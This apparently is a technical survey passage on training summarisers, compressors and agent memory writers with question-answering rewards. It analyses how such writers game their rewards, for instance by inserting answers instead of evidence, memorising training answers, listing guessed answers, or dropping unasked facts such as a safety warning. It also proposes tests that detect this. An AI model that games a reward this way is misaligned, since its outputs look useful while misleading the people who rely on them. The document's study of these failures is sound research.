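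The check also allows partial solutions. In one of the paper's examples, the original problem asks for the sum of the multiples of 3 between 100 and 200. The rewrite asks for the sum of a series that goes from 102 to 198 in steps of 3. The rewriter has already found the two end points, and Zhou and colleagues count this as a useful clarification.

The penalty would be difficult to apply to summaries, because a summary is supposed to make answers easier to predict than they are from the question alone. A maths problem already contains everything needed to solve it, so a sudden jump in the answer's predictability is suspicious. If the bare question were the baseline for summaries, the check would penalise a summary of the bridge report for including the load limit. Using the full report as the baseline would avoid that, but could still penalise an honest extract that saved the reader a long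 search.

Removing the penalty lowered accuracy on new problems by 0.6 to 2.2 points, depending on the test and the model that solved the problems. In *Thinking as Compression*, removing the gate raised accuracy. The results may differ because the rewriter went through the same 2,048 maths problems six times and could have learned their answers, which would not help on new problems. The writer in *Thinking as Compression* can look up the answer to a new question in the context it receives, so its shortcut also works on test questions and a high test score cannot rule it out.

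### Asking a different question

In the *question-swap test*, a developer has the writer produce an artifact for one question, then gives it to the reader with a different question about the same source. The developer needs to compare the reader's score with its score when it has no text and its score when it has an artifact of the same length written without seeing any question.

*Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (2026) uses this design for text that an application shortens while answering one question and then reuses for later ones. A model judges whether each sentence is needed for the known question, and the compressor keeps the sentences most likely to be needed. This beat random deletion on the known question. On the later questions in MultiRC, a reading test with several questions per passage, the best methods were LLMLingua-2 and a hybrid that combines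 sentence selection with LLMLingua-2's choice of words. These methods only delete text, so they cannot write an answer into it, and any failure on a later question comes from what they removed.

With a writer that composes its own text, the choice of the new question matters a great deal:

| Artifact written for "How far short of its design load is the bridge?" | How far short? | What is the current safe load? | Who led the inspection? |
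|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge is 14 tonnes short of its design load." | Yes | No | No |
| "Design load 40 tonnes, current safe load 26 tonnes." | Yes, if the reader can subtract | Yes | No |

The question about the safe load distinguishes the two artifacts because it depends on the same evidence as the original question. The question about the inspector does not, because both artifacts leave the name out. To detect answer insertion, a developer should therefore swap in questions that share evidence with the original. Unrelated questions measure how much else the artifact has kept. The table also shows why training can favour insertion, since a weak reader may get the subtraction wrong given only the evidence.

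If an artifact contains both the evidence and the answer, a developer can change the answer to test whether the reader is copying it. For example, the artifact might give the figures 40 and 26 but falsely state that the bridge is 19 tonnes short. A reader that replies "19 tonnes" is copying the stated answer rather than calculating it from the figures.

Researchers can also swap the question given to the writer. *Beyond Compressing Everything* (2026) gave a general query to CoMem, a compressor that normally receives the user's question. The real question gave the best results, but the general query kept much of the performance, so developers could prepare the compressed memories in advance and reuse them. CoMem's training also encourages it to retain information from the whole context, so a writer trained only on whether the reader answers correctly might do much worse.

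*Thinking as Compression* calls its traces reusable, but it tested them with different readers on the same question. LoCoMo has many questions about each conversation, so a trace written for one question could be tested on the others. Each trace contains only about 1% of the conversation, so a reader would probably score little better on most of the other questions than it would with no text at all.

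## Leaving out what no question asks about

A summary can overfit the questions used to score it even when it contains no inserted answers. Every sentence may be true and copied word for word from the source, and the reader may answer every question from proper evidence, yet the facts that no question covers may be missing. Whenever the reward penalises length, it favours this outcome, because those facts make the summary longer without helping the reader answer any of the questions.

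### The keep-or-drop rule

Suppose a developer subtracts a price $L$ for each token of the artifact, so that the reward is

$$R(a) = S(a) - L\,|a|$$

where $|a|$ is the length in tokens. Now take one fact that could go into the summary. It bears on a share $p$ of the probes, it raises the reader's average mark on those probes by $g$, and it takes up $c$ tokens. Adding it raises the probe score by $pg$ and the charge for length by $Lc$, so the reward goes up only if

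$$p\,g > L\,c$$

At a price of 0.0005 per token, a 20-token fact costs 0.01:

| Fact in the bridge report | $p$ | $g$ | Tokens | $pg$ | $Lc$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current safe load | 2% | 1 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Kept |
| Material of the deck, which the reader often guesses | 2% | 0.4 | 20 | 0.008 | 0.01 | Dropped |
| How the inspectors measured the corrosion | 2% | 1 | 60 | 0.02 | 0.03 | Dropped |
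| Warning that road salt could weaken a damaged cable | 0.2% | 1 | 20 | 0.002 | 0.01 | Dropped |

The rule has no term for what happens to someone who doesn't know the fact, so the sum is the same even if the warning could prevent a collapse. A developer could weight the probes about the warning more heavily, and in this example any weight above 5 would keep the warning, but the developer would first have to know it was there.

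Drawing the probes from real users' questions would not keep the warning in the summary either, if only one question in 500 is about it. The probe score would then estimate $U$ accurately, but a summary without the warning would still score higher. People seldom ask about a danger they haven't heard of, and a warning is useful largely because it reaches people who did not ask, which neither $S$ nor $U$ measures.

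The writer doesn't need to make this calculation, because the rewards in training have the same effect. If every training report comes with ten probes, a type of warning that is relevant to 0.2% of probes will be tested in about one report in fifty. Over fifty reports, a writer that always includes such warnings loses 0.5 to the length penalty and gains 0.1 from the one probe that tests them. Training therefore makes the writer more likely to leave warnings out of any later report, even though some probes did test them.

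A hard limit on length has the same effect as a penalty per token. If the summary may have 800 tokens and every fact takes 20, the best-scoring summary contains the 40 facts with the highest $pg$. (When facts differ in length, the ranking is roughly by $pg/c$.) If the fortieth fact has a $pg$ of 0.01, every fact ranked below it is left out, just as it would be with a penalty of 0.01/20 = 0.0005 per token. The limit and the penalty differ only when there is room to spare, because the penalty gives the writer a reason to leave that room empty.

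Developers use both length penalties and strict token limits. In *SUMONE*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) subtract $\lambda|S|/L_{\max}$ from a quality score, a penalty of $\lambda/L_{\max}$ per token, although their score is based on reconstructing hidden parts of the source rather than on questions. In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) set a strict token limit and reward a summary for making chosen targets easier to predict, such as the answers to questions about a scientific paper. They show that raising the limit reduces the unavoidable loss of information about the targets until the summary contains everything needed to predict them. Raising it further doesn't increase this part of the reward, whatever else the scientific paper contains.

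Zakazov and colleagues combined the two. Their length reward applies no penalty up to a target ratio and a penalty that grows at a constant rate beyond it. They also tried rewarding the compressor for how well a model could predict the answers to questions from the compressed text. The compressor learned to list many possible answers instead of compressing the text properly. This fits the rule, because a likely answer has a high $pg$ for its few tokens, while the explanation around it adds length and may add nothing to the score. They switched to a reward based on summaries of the original.

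If no fact earned any marks, the rule would drop everything. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) reports trying something close to this with a model that summarises unfinished reasoning so that a second model can continue it. After 40 training steps on a length penalty alone, the median summary was 139 tokens long, and accuracy on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, fell sharply to 48.1%.

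The rule is only an approximation because it treats each fact separately. For example, the reader needs both the 40 tonnes and the 26 tonnes to work out how far the bridge falls short of its design load. Each figure has a $g$ of zero if the other is missing, so a writer that has learned to drop one gets no reward for keeping the other. A fact that the reader can infer from the rest of the summary also has a $g$ near zero, but leaving it out does little harm.

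### Questions taken from human summaries

Early work on training summarisers this way took its questions from human-written summaries. In 2018, Arumae and Liu used CNN news articles, which come with a few sentences of human-written highlights. They turned each highlight into a question by blanking out a name or the main verb. The summariser selected words from the article, and its reward depended on how well a small network could fill the blanks from those words.

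One abstract begins "The first vials of an Ebola vaccine should land in Liberia Friday", which gives blanks for "Ebola", "land" and "Liberia". The article also mentions a second vaccine, from Merck and NewLink. Unless another sentence of the abstract mentions it, no question can be about it, and its $p$ is zero.

Articles averaged 29.8 sentences and abstracts 3.54. Arumae and Liu wrote that if a sentence in the abstract produced no question, its content "will be left out of the system summary", so they made sure that every sentence in the abstract could produce one. The same reasoning applies to everything in the article that the abstract leaves out, since that content produces no question either.

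Their full reward had four parts:

$$R = R_{\text{answers}} + \gamma R_{\text{overlap}} - \alpha R_{\text{breaks}} - \beta R_{\text{size}}$$

$R_{\text{answers}}$ is the average log-probability of the correct answers. $R_{\text{overlap}}$ is the share of the abstract's two-word sequences that also appear in the summary. $R_{\text{breaks}}$ counts how often the summariser switches between selecting and skipping words. $R_{\text{size}}$ measures how far the selected share of the text is from a target of 40%.

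The last three terms discourage a bare list of answers. Without the penalty for breaks, the summariser could pick out "Ebola" and "Liberia" and skip everything between them. Selecting a lone word in the middle of an article creates two breaks, and selecting its neighbours as well creates no more, so the summariser tends to include the phrase around an answer. The size term penalises summaries that are too short as well as those that are too long, so the summariser has to fill the space even after it has covered the questions. Some content that no question asks about can therefore survive because it is next to an answer. But nothing in the reward favours a fact for being important, and the overlap term pulls the selection further towards the abstract.

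The trained system reached a ROUGE-2 score (overlap in two-word sequences) of 11.6, compared with 10.9 for the best earlier system in the comparison. When the number of questions per article rose from one to five, ROUGE-2 on the validation articles fell from 11.2 to 10.8. Arumae and Liu suspected that the texts were too short for extra questions to matter, since they used at most 100 words of each article. Each sentence of an abstract supplied one question, and most abstracts had fewer than five sentences, so the extra questions were often repeats. Going from four questions to five did not change the number of distinct answers. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether broader questions would have preserved more of the article. ROUGE could not have measured this anyway, because it compared each summary with the same abstract that supplied the questions.

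Arumae and Liu (2019), in *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards*, extended the method to 400 words of each article and up to ten questions. The reward had the same four parts, including an "adequacy" term that counted single words shared with the abstract. On CNN articles, the version with questions about names scored 27.4 on ROUGE-1 (overlap in single words), a version trained without questions scored 16.4, and the first three sentences of each article scored 28.8. The questions may not explain the whole gap between the two versions, because the weaker one was also trained without reinforcement learning, and so without the adequacy term, which rewards almost exactly what ROUGE-1 measures.

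The same paper contains figures that give a rough idea of $g$. It compares how often a network filled the blanks correctly with no text at all and with an ideal extract, made of the article's words that also appear in the abstract:

| Blanked word | No text | Ideal extract | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 15.8% | 54.0% | 38.2 points |
| Subject or object | 24.4% | 48.6% | 24.2 points |
| Main verb | 34.9% | 44.9% | 10.0 points |

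These gains come from a whole extract, not one fact, so they only illustrate the scale. To be worth including, the 20-token fact in the bridge example would have to bear on 2.6% of the probes if $g$ is 0.38, and on 10% if $g$ is 0.10. The choice of which word to blank out can therefore determine what a summariser keeps, regardless of how important the content is.

Arumae and Liu also had online workers fill in blanks about 80 news articles, using summaries as an aid. The workers got 62.3% right with the question-trained system and 52.3% with an earlier system that writes its own sentences, yet they rated both at 2.14 out of 5 for informativeness. The blanks again came from human abstracts, so the accuracy figure favours a summariser trained on such blanks and would not fall if that summariser left out everything the blanks don't cover. The test also used only 20 articles per system, which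 is too few to draw firm conclusions from either comparison.

Questions that blank out a name can lead a summariser to keep the name and leave out what the person did. Huang, Wu and Wang (2020), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Abstractive Summarization with Semantic-Driven Cloze Reward*, tried to prevent this by asking about relations. Software extracted statements such as "Federal Reserve increases interest rates" from the reference summary, and each question blanked out either the verb or the two things it connects. A reader then chose among four options. One wrong option swapped the two things, so a summary that only mentioned both would not be enough to rule it out, although common sense would be enough in this example. The reward was the reader's average probability for the correct options, multiplied by 0.05 and added to a ROUGE score.

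Adding the question reward to the ROUGE reward in training raised ROUGE-2 from 33.95 to 34.97 on New York Times articles and from 17.93 to 20.22 on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. These scores have the same weakness as the earlier ones because the questions, the ROUGE reward and the final test all relied on human summaries of the same kind.

However, Huang and colleagues also ran a test that could detect when a summary left out important content that the reference summary didn't include either. Three judges read 100 articles in full and rated how well each summary covered the important information. The complete system got 4.12 out of 5, and a version without the question reward got 3.94. The complete system stated a fact without the context it needed, or in the wrong context, in 14% of its summaries, and the other version did so in 26%. But the other version also lacked a component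 that represents the article as a network of linked facts, so the test doesn't show how much the questions contributed.

Human summaries are a reasonable source of questions about news, because an editor has already judged what most readers will want. This makes $p$ at least loosely related to importance. The relationship is weaker for a reader with other needs, such as an engineer planning repairs from a report whose abstract was written for a finance committee.

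### Cutting until a question fails

Language models can now write questions directly from the source, without a human summary. Gorischek's *Knowledge Compressor* describes a prototype from GitHub Next, a research group at GitHub, that shortens technical documentation for use in prompts. A model first extracts questions and answers from the article, and the system discards any question that a model cannot answer from the original in a fresh context. An agent then edits the article repeatedly, counting tokens and running the questions much as a programmer runs unit tests to check whether a change has broken a program.

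An agent could avoid failing questions by cutting very little. To prevent this, the system can require at least one question to fail before the run ends. It reports which question failed, so the agent can restore the missing material. In Gorischek's example, this process used 24 questions to cut an article about a fictional build cache (a store of compiled software) from 996 tokens to 480. It cost about $2 and would pay for itself after roughly 2,000 uses.

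If every question has to pass, the agent must keep any fact that a question depends on, however long it is. A fact that no question depends on has a $pg$ of zero, and the agent can remove it without failing a test. Requiring a test to fail increases the pressure to cut, because the agent has to keep removing material until it reaches something that a question covers.

In this example, the breadth of the questions is the main safeguard for the rest of the article. There is one question for every 42 tokens, and together they cover nearly every sentence. Six are about why something is so, which helps preserve explanations as well as facts. The questions still miss some details, such as whether the cache stays available while a storage node restarts, though a reader could infer this because any one of three copies is enough. The agent can also read the original and may choose to keep a fact that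 no question covers.

A long document is harder to cover as thoroughly. With the same number of questions per token, a 10,000-token report would need about 240 questions, and the agent would have to rerun many of them after each round of cuts. With fewer questions, more of the report would depend on the agent's judgement.

Gorischek concludes that typical technical documentation can lose half its tokens without becoming much less useful to language models. The post reports no test with questions the agent had not used, so it supports that conclusion only for content covered by the questions it did use. Comparing the original with the shortened article fact by fact would show what else went missing.

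### The shortest selection that still works

Tungsununtham, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2026), in *EFFCOMP*, take the same pressure further, for a system that sees the user's question. EffComp receives documents that a search has found and selects the sentences a language model needs to answer that one question. If $\tau$ is the share of the text it keeps, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} \alpha + (1-\alpha)(1-\tau) & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -(1-\alpha)(1-\tau) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

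With $\alpha$ set to 0.95, length changes the reward very little but can still matter in training. A correct answer gets a reward of 0.995 if EffComp keeps 10% of the text and 0.999 if it keeps 2%. EffComp trains with a version of GRPO, in groups of eight selections, and dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify this difference. Suppose all eight selections lead to the correct answer, four with 10% of the text and four with 2%. The mean reward is 0.997 and the standard deviation is 0.002, so the shorter selections get an advantage of +1 and the longer ones −1. The advantages would be the same with $\alpha$ at 0.5.

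If one of the eight fails, the standard deviation rises to about 0.34, and the difference in length changes the advantage by only about 0.01. Length therefore hardly matters when only some selections fail, but it determines the whole advantage once they all succeed. When all eight fail, the longest selection gets the highest advantage, which pushes the selector to keep more.

Training also stores the best selection found so far for each question and teaches the selector to imitate it. The best selection is usually the shortest one that has led to a correct answer, even if it did so by luck. Tungsununtham and colleagues reduce this risk by excluding questions that the language model can answer without any text. They point out that such questions would encourage the selector to discard every sentence, which is what the keep-or-drop rule does when $g$ is zero.

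On HotpotQA, accuracy was 36.3% with about one fortieth of the text and 34.6% with all of it. The first stage of training taught the selector to keep only sentences that contain the answer, and the selector then found 75.8% of the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. Adding the second stage, which uses the reward, raised this to 91.1%, because it also taught the selector to keep the linking sentences that don't contain the answer. This measures omission, but only of what the current question needs.

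Nothing in EffComp preserves the remaining content, and for a selection that serves one question and is then thrown away, nothing has to. The loss would matter if someone reused the selection. The nearest thing to a test of that is an experiment in which the selector, trained only on HotpotQA, shortened documents before a model summarised them. The table gives ROUGE-L scores, which measure the longest sequence of words shared with a reference summary, and the share of the text kept:

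| Text given to the summarising model | GovReport | Multi-News | QMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full documents | 18.8 | 18.2 | 19.2 |
| LongLLMLingua | 19.0 (22%) | 18.1 (32%) | 19.0 (26%) |
| EffComp, about a fifth kept | 17.4 (20%) | 16.9 (19%) | 18.1 (20%) |
| EffComp, length chosen by the selector | 16.9 (8%) | 17.8 (71%) | 18.8 (53%) |

EffComp did worse than LongLLMLingua throughout, and Tungsununtham and colleagues warn that it may not suit summarisation. Still, the losses look small. On GovReport, a set of government reports, removing 92% of the text lowered the score by 1.9 points. The small drop may be due more to the weakness of word-overlap scores than to the quality of the selector. New questions about each shortened report would measure more clearly what the selector had removed.

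## Agent memory and context compression trained on question answering

EffComp can discard its selection once it has answered the question, but an agent's notes have to last longer. An agent that repairs software, or talks with the same customer for months, eventually produces more text than its model can read at once. Well before that point, the extra text makes the model slower and less accurate. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collected 208 logs of agents working on websites, code, databases and games. The logs averaged about 57,500 tokens, and the longest had almost a million. An agent can write notes as it goes and work from them later, but it has to choose what to write down before anyone knows which details it will need.

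Several groups now use question answering to train the model that writes the notes. In the first three systems below, that model is never given the questions, so the main risk is overfitting to the types of questions asked.

### How answers become a reward for notes

In *Mem-α*, a program cuts the history into chunks. The writer reads one chunk at a time, together with the memory so far, and uses tools to insert, update or delete entries. After the last chunk, a fixed search tool finds the entries that best match each question and passes them to a frozen reader. The reader's score then goes into the reward for every step that built the memory. The full reward for step $t$ is

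$$r_t = r_1 + r_{2,t} + \beta\Big(1 - \frac{l_m}{l_c}\Big) + \gamma\, r_{4,t}$$

Here $r_1$ is the probe score and $r_{2,t}$ is the share of tool calls that ran correctly. The third term compares the length of the memory, $l_m$, with the length of the history, $l_c$. The last term is the share of memory operations that a language model judges valid, for example because an event was added to the list of events rather than the list of general facts. In the main experiments, $\beta$ is 0.05.

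Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MemBuilder*, wanted a reward for each session, meaning one conversation in a long series, because a single score at the end of dozens of sessions does not show which notes helped. They use

$$r = v\, s\,(1 - \lambda\ell)$$

where $v$ is 1 if the writer's output is well formed and 0 otherwise, $s$ is the share of that session's questions the reader gets right, and $\ell$ is a length penalty between 0 and 1.

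*Learning to Remember* rewards the writer with the average answer score plus half a mark for valid tool use. The writer produces 16 versions of the memory for each history, and all of them are tested on the same questions. Suppose one version averages 0.8 and the others 0.7, because only the first recorded the bridge's safe load. Training then reinforces every session that contributed to the first version, including any that recorded only padding.

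| | *Mem-α* | Shen and colleagues | *Learning to Remember* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the questions | Existing datasets, such as SQuAD and HotpotQA | A stronger language model, for each session | The set that belongs to each training history |
| Do they stay fixed? | Yes, for each history | Yes, from before reinforcement learning begins | One sample serves all 16 memories |
| What the answers reward | Every step, by the final score | The notes on that session | Every session, by the average score |
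| Charge for length | $0.05\, l_m/l_c$ | Up to a share $\lambda$ of the score | None |

MemBuilder's questions cover a history most evenly, because each session has its own set. The stronger model writes them after reading the session and the most similar earlier notes, so some test connections between sessions. But it writes them only once, so if its questions tend to cover events but not the reasons behind them, the writer can learn to leave those reasons out of its notes, and no later question will correct this.

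Another part of MemBuilder could strengthen such a habit. The system stores events, general facts and routines separately, and it counts how often the reader retrieves each kind while answering. The kind retrieved most gets larger training updates. If most questions are about events, the writer therefore improves faster at recording events than at recording routines.

The length penalty discourages cutting the notes down to only what the questions cover. For those three kinds of memory, the penalty is zero when the notes are about as long as a stronger model's notes on the same session, and it grows if they become much longer or much shorter. A writer that drops content the questions don't cover must therefore fill the space with something to avoid the penalty, although nothing in the reward favours the dropped content.

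### What a higher charge for length removes

*Mem-α* includes an experiment that shows where the cuts fall. It trained the writer with four values of $\beta$ and tested it on several kinds of material. SQuAD asks factual questions about Wikipedia passages. In NLU and PubMed, the history consists of labelled examples, and the reader has to classify new items from the notes. BookSum asks for a summary of a book. Each cell gives the score, followed by the length of the memory in thousands of tokens:

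| $\beta$ | SQuAD | NLU | PubMed | BookSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.817 (9.7) | 0.629 (5.4) | 0.572 (12.5) | 0.183 (4.5) |
| 0.05 | 0.786 (10.1) | 0.658 (6.5) | 0.545 (12.3) | 0.187 (2.2) |
| 0.2 | 0.822 (9.8) | 0.176 (0.8) | 0.401 (0.4) | 0.193 (3.0) |
| 0.4 | 0.691 (8.8) | 0.405 (1.4) | 0.455 (1.3) | 0.201 (1.5) |

When $\beta$ rose from 0.05 to 0.2, the writer kept almost all of its notes on the Wikipedia passages but discarded 88% of those on NLU and 97% of those on PubMed. The keep-or-drop rule may explain this, because a fact from Wikipedia may be the whole answer to a question, while one labelled example among hundreds makes a correct classification only slightly more likely. The writer can act on this difference without seeing the questions, since a list of labelled examples looks very different from an encyclopedia article.

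The length penalty is tiny. For a history of 10,000 tokens, a 20-token entry lowers the reward by 0.0001 at $\beta = 0.05$ and 0.0004 at $\beta = 0.2$. But as with EffComp, GRPO can magnify the effect of a small difference in length when several memories answer the questions about equally well. The results are also uneven. NLU scores were higher at $\beta = 0.4$ than at $\beta = 0.2$, with only slightly longer notes, so some of the differences are probably due to chance in training.

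BookSum shows the opposite problem. Going from no penalty to the default penalty halved the length of the notes on books, and the score hardly changed. The score doesn't show whether the lost half was padding or detail that a summary doesn't need but a reader with a specific question would.

With the default penalty, training mostly taught the note-writing model to keep more. Its notes grew from an average of 3,900 tokens to 7,900, and its average score rose from 0.389 to 0.642. On SQuAD, the notes were almost as long as the histories, which averaged about 10,600 tokens. A model that copies nearly everything can't overfit much by leaving things out, so these results don't show how it would behave if its notes were limited to, say, a tenth of the history's length.

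*Mem-α* also leaves out conflict resolution, which means revising or removing a stored fact when new evidence contradicts it. The paper otherwise follows the categories of the benchmark MemoryAgentBench, but it excludes this one on the grounds that the existing tests are unrealistic. If one inspection set the bridge's limit at 26 tonnes and the next lowered it to 20, no training question was designed to check that the writer had replaced the old figure.

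### Correct answers that the notes don't support

A reward for correct answers says little about the notes if the reader can find the answers elsewhere. In *Learning to Remember*, the reader can search the original history as well as the notes. One experiment removed the note-taking stage and trained a version that relied on this search alone:

| Test | With notes | Without notes |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 46.6 | 44.2 |
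| LongMemEval | 51.6 | 48.8 |
| MSC, chats over several sessions | 66.2 | 27.4 |
| TREC-Fine, classification of questions | 75.0 | 28.0 |

The notes added less than three points on LoCoMo and LongMemEval, another test of memory for long conversations, but made a large difference elsewhere. In training, all 16 versions of a memory have the same search tool, so its average contribution cancels out when GRPO compares them. But a note adds no reward if the search would have found the fact anyway. Leaving such facts out of the notes makes sense while the agent still has the original history. If someone later deletes the history and keeps only the notes, those facts are lost, and nothing in the notes shows that they are missing.

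Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this problem directly in *AWM*. Their agent answers questions about long documents by looking at page images and taking notes on what it finds. A frozen reader then tries to answer each question using only the notes. It might be able to answer from a note that the self-sufficiency rate in 2020 was 4.7%, but not from one that a chart "shows trends".

Before any training, the agent answered 172 of 500 questions correctly, but for 43 of those (25.0%), the reader failed when given only the notes. When the researchers gave the agent the right pages, it answered 181 correctly, and the reader failed on 42.5% of those using only the notes. Better access to the evidence did not lead to better notes, perhaps because the agent had less need to write things down when it could see the right pages.

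Zhou and colleagues then built a reward with four values:

| Agent's answer | Reader's answer from notes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 2 |
| Correct | Wrong | 0 |
| Wrong | Correct | −0.1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −1 |

Under GRPO, the effect of a correct answer without supporting notes depends on the other attempts. If two of eight attempts are correct but lack supporting notes and the other six fail completely, the mean reward is −0.75 and the two get an advantage of about +1.7. If all eight answers are correct but only four have supporting notes, the mean is 1 and the four without support get −1. In the second case, a reward for the final answer alone would score all eight attempts equally and provide no training signal.

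On MMLongBench-Doc, a test with long documents, the new reward raised accuracy to 53.9%, 2.3 points higher than training on final answers alone. It lowered the share of correct answers that had no supporting notes by 2.7 points, a modest effect for a reward designed to do this. The reward also does not prevent answer insertion: the agent knows the question while it takes notes, so it can write the answer into them. Zhou and colleagues say their test does not fully verify whether the notes are grounded in the document.

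Note-taking can be much easier when an agent is given the question in advance, so results from such agents may not apply to notes for unknown questions. *Learning to Remember* compared two versions of MemAgent, a system that rewrites a running summary as it reads. The version given the question scored 60.4 on LoCoMo and 55.4 on LongMemEval, while the version without it scored 25.4 and 7.6. On five of six classification tests, however, the version without the question did better, for example by 41 to 13 on Clinic, which involves sorting users' requests. An agent that is given the item to classify may keep only similar examples and miss the ones that define the other categories.

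### LoCoMo and LongMemEval as sets of probes

Much of the evidence on trained memory comes from the benchmarks LoCoMo and LongMemEval. LoCoMo has about 200 questions on each of ten long conversations between fictional people, while each of LongMemEval's 500 questions has its own history of roughly 40 chats between a user and an assistant.

LoCoMo therefore tests each memory thoroughly but covers very few sources. Questions about the same conversation are not independent, because they share speakers and topics, and sometimes the same piece of evidence. A standard formula estimates how many independent questions would give as much information:

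$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (\bar{n} - 1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions, $\bar{n}$ is the number per conversation, and $\rho$ is the correlation between marks on two questions about the same conversation. For 1,307 questions on ten conversations, a correlation of only 0.05 reduces the effective number of questions to about 175, which is a small sample for detecting improvements of one or two points.

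LongMemEval covers far more histories but has only one question about each. Its average score can show whether a writer tends to keep what is needed, but it reveals almost nothing about any particular memory, because the writer could have dropped everything except the one fact needed for the answer. Shen and colleagues train on LongMemEval's histories but have a model write new questions for every session, so each history has many more questions.

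Both benchmarks also contain many questions that test reasoning as much as memory. One LongMemEval question is how many days passed between when a user started watering a herb garden and the first harvest. The reader could get the subtraction wrong even if the notes contain both dates. In one test set of 415 LongMemEval questions, 119 are about time and 118 require information from several sessions, together 57% of the set. If the reader fails on such a question, the writer gets no credit even if it recorded all the evidence.

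This rewards the writer for doing the reasoning itself. MemBuilder has an operation that merges related events into a conclusion, so the reader has less to work out. The merged note keeps references to the original events, so a reader can check the conclusion or answer a different question about the same events. Training only on the probe score would not reward the writer for keeping those references.

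The training questions cover a narrower range than what users might ask. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (Petrov, Gusak and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the memory company xmemory, distinguishes six kinds of question that people put to a memory: questions about a topic, a single fact, a complete list, the current state of something, a link between records, and absence. To answer a question about absence, such as "Which decisions have not been revisited?", the notes must cover every decision, including those that seemed unimportant at the time. Because xmemory sells structured storage, it has an interest in stressing such questions. Still, a writer could do well on questions about single facts while dropping much of what a complete list would need.

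### Does the mix of training questions matter?

*What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* comes closest to a direct test of type-level overfitting. It trained three copies of a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, with the same method. The first copy trained on 152 questions from LoCoMo, the second on those plus 60 from LongMemEval, and the third on the 60 alone. The study then tested all three, and the untrained model, on 1,307 questions from LoCoMo and 415 from LongMemEval. The scores are F1, the measure of word overlap with the expected answer:

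| Test questions | Number | Untrained | Trained on LoCoMo | Trained on both | Trained on LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of LoCoMo | 1,307 | 0.119 | 0.123 | 0.131 | 0.120 |
| All of LongMemEval | 415 | 0.141 | 0.147 | 0.155 | 0.151 |
| Facts that changed | 64 | 0.124 | 0.121 | 0.147 | 0.123 |
| Several sessions | 118 | 0.073 | 0.078 | 0.083 | 0.079 |
| What the assistant said | 39 | 0.106 | 0.163 | 0.159 | 0.149 |
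| User's preferences | 20 | 0.190 | 0.169 | 0.169 | 0.177 |
| What the user said | 55 | 0.196 | 0.229 | 0.231 | 0.221 |
| Time | 119 | 0.194 | 0.182 | 0.192 | 0.202 |

The three trained copies differ by at most 0.008 on LongMemEval as a whole, but by up to 0.026 on questions about facts that changed. Training on LoCoMo lowered the score for questions about time from 0.194 to 0.182, while training on LongMemEval raised it to 0.202. The study concludes that the mix of training questions affects a model's accuracy on particular question types more than its overall accuracy.

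Type-level overfitting would produce this pattern, but chance could produce much the same one. The overall difference between two models is a weighted average of their differences on each type, so at least one type must differ by at least as much as the whole. Chance differences are also larger on small groups of questions. They are typically about 2.5 times as large on 64 questions as on 415, which would account for much of the contrast between 0.008 and 0.026. The study does not claim that the gains on individual types are statistically robust. The three copies also received different amounts of training, from 45 to 106 updates.

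The scoring is also a problem, because a wrong answer can score higher than a correct one. When asked which music service a user had been using, one trained copy correctly named Spotify in a 14-word sentence. By the usual F1 formula, this answer scores only 0.13, because the other 13 words are not in the expected answer. For the herb garden question, the expected answer was "24 days", and the copy trained on LongMemEval estimated 33 days. That wrong answer scores 0.20 because it contains the word "days". Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 could therefore come from the length and wording of the answers. The study counts the herb garden answer as a sign of skill with time, because the untrained model had declined to answer.

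The copy trained on both benchmarks had the highest F1 on each, but a language model that also scored the answers from 1 to 5 rated it lower than the untrained model, with 3.22 against 3.27 on LoCoMo and 3.36 against 3.39 on LongMemEval.

The study's results for each type of LoCoMo question are even harder to use, because they don't match the reported totals. Weighted by the number of questions, they average 0.131 for the copy trained on LoCoMo and 0.120 for the copy trained on both LoCoMo and LongMemEval, but the reported totals are 0.123 and 0.131. The untrained model and the copy trained on LongMemEval also have the same figures as each other for every question type. The columns may be mislabelled. The results for each type of LongMemEval question do match their totals.

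Even a clear result would have applied to trained writers only by analogy, because the memory was built by fixed rules. For LongMemEval, the researchers deleted every assistant reply of more than 40 words because they considered such replies mostly generic advice with no useful facts about the user. This halved the memory and raised the average F1 during training by 22%. A trained writer might well learn the same rule from the same questions. The rule suits a benchmark whose questions are mostly about the user, but it would not serve someone who wanted to know what the assistant had recommended.

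### Gains on other benchmarks

Several systems do well on benchmarks they were not trained on, which seems to be evidence against type-level overfitting. MemBuilder was trained only on LongMemEval's histories and scored 84.23% on LoCoMo, ahead of Claude 4.5 Sonnet in the same memory system. *All-in-One Memory* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained AiO-Mem on a tenth of LoCoMo. AiO-Mem averaged 74.7 on nine tasks from MemoryAgentBench, 8.3 points above the next best system, and led by 3.9 points on PersonaMem, which tests whether a system can keep track of a user's changing profile.

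AiO-Mem is a poor test of overfitting in notes, though. It divides the whole history into events and stores each one in full, with a summary and other search aids. The trained model then searches this store and writes a short working memory for a question it already knows. The store still contains whatever the working memory leaves out. The 8.3-point gap is also between AiO-Mem and a different system, so it reflects both the training and the store. On LoCoMo, the base model already scored 55.8 F1, and the complete system reached 61.0.

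Better scores on a second benchmark can also result from overlap between the two sets of questions. In the earlier example of a report with 200 facts and a summary with room for 40, suppose the training benchmark asks about 25 names and 25 dates, and a second benchmark asks about the same 25 dates and 25 costs. A writer that fills its 40 places with names and dates will keep about 20 of the dates. It scores 40% on the second benchmark, twice as much as a random selection would, yet its summary contains no costs, loads or causes. A gain on a second benchmark shows that the writer has learned something useful beyond the first set of questions, but it does not measure how well the summary covers content that neither benchmark asks about.

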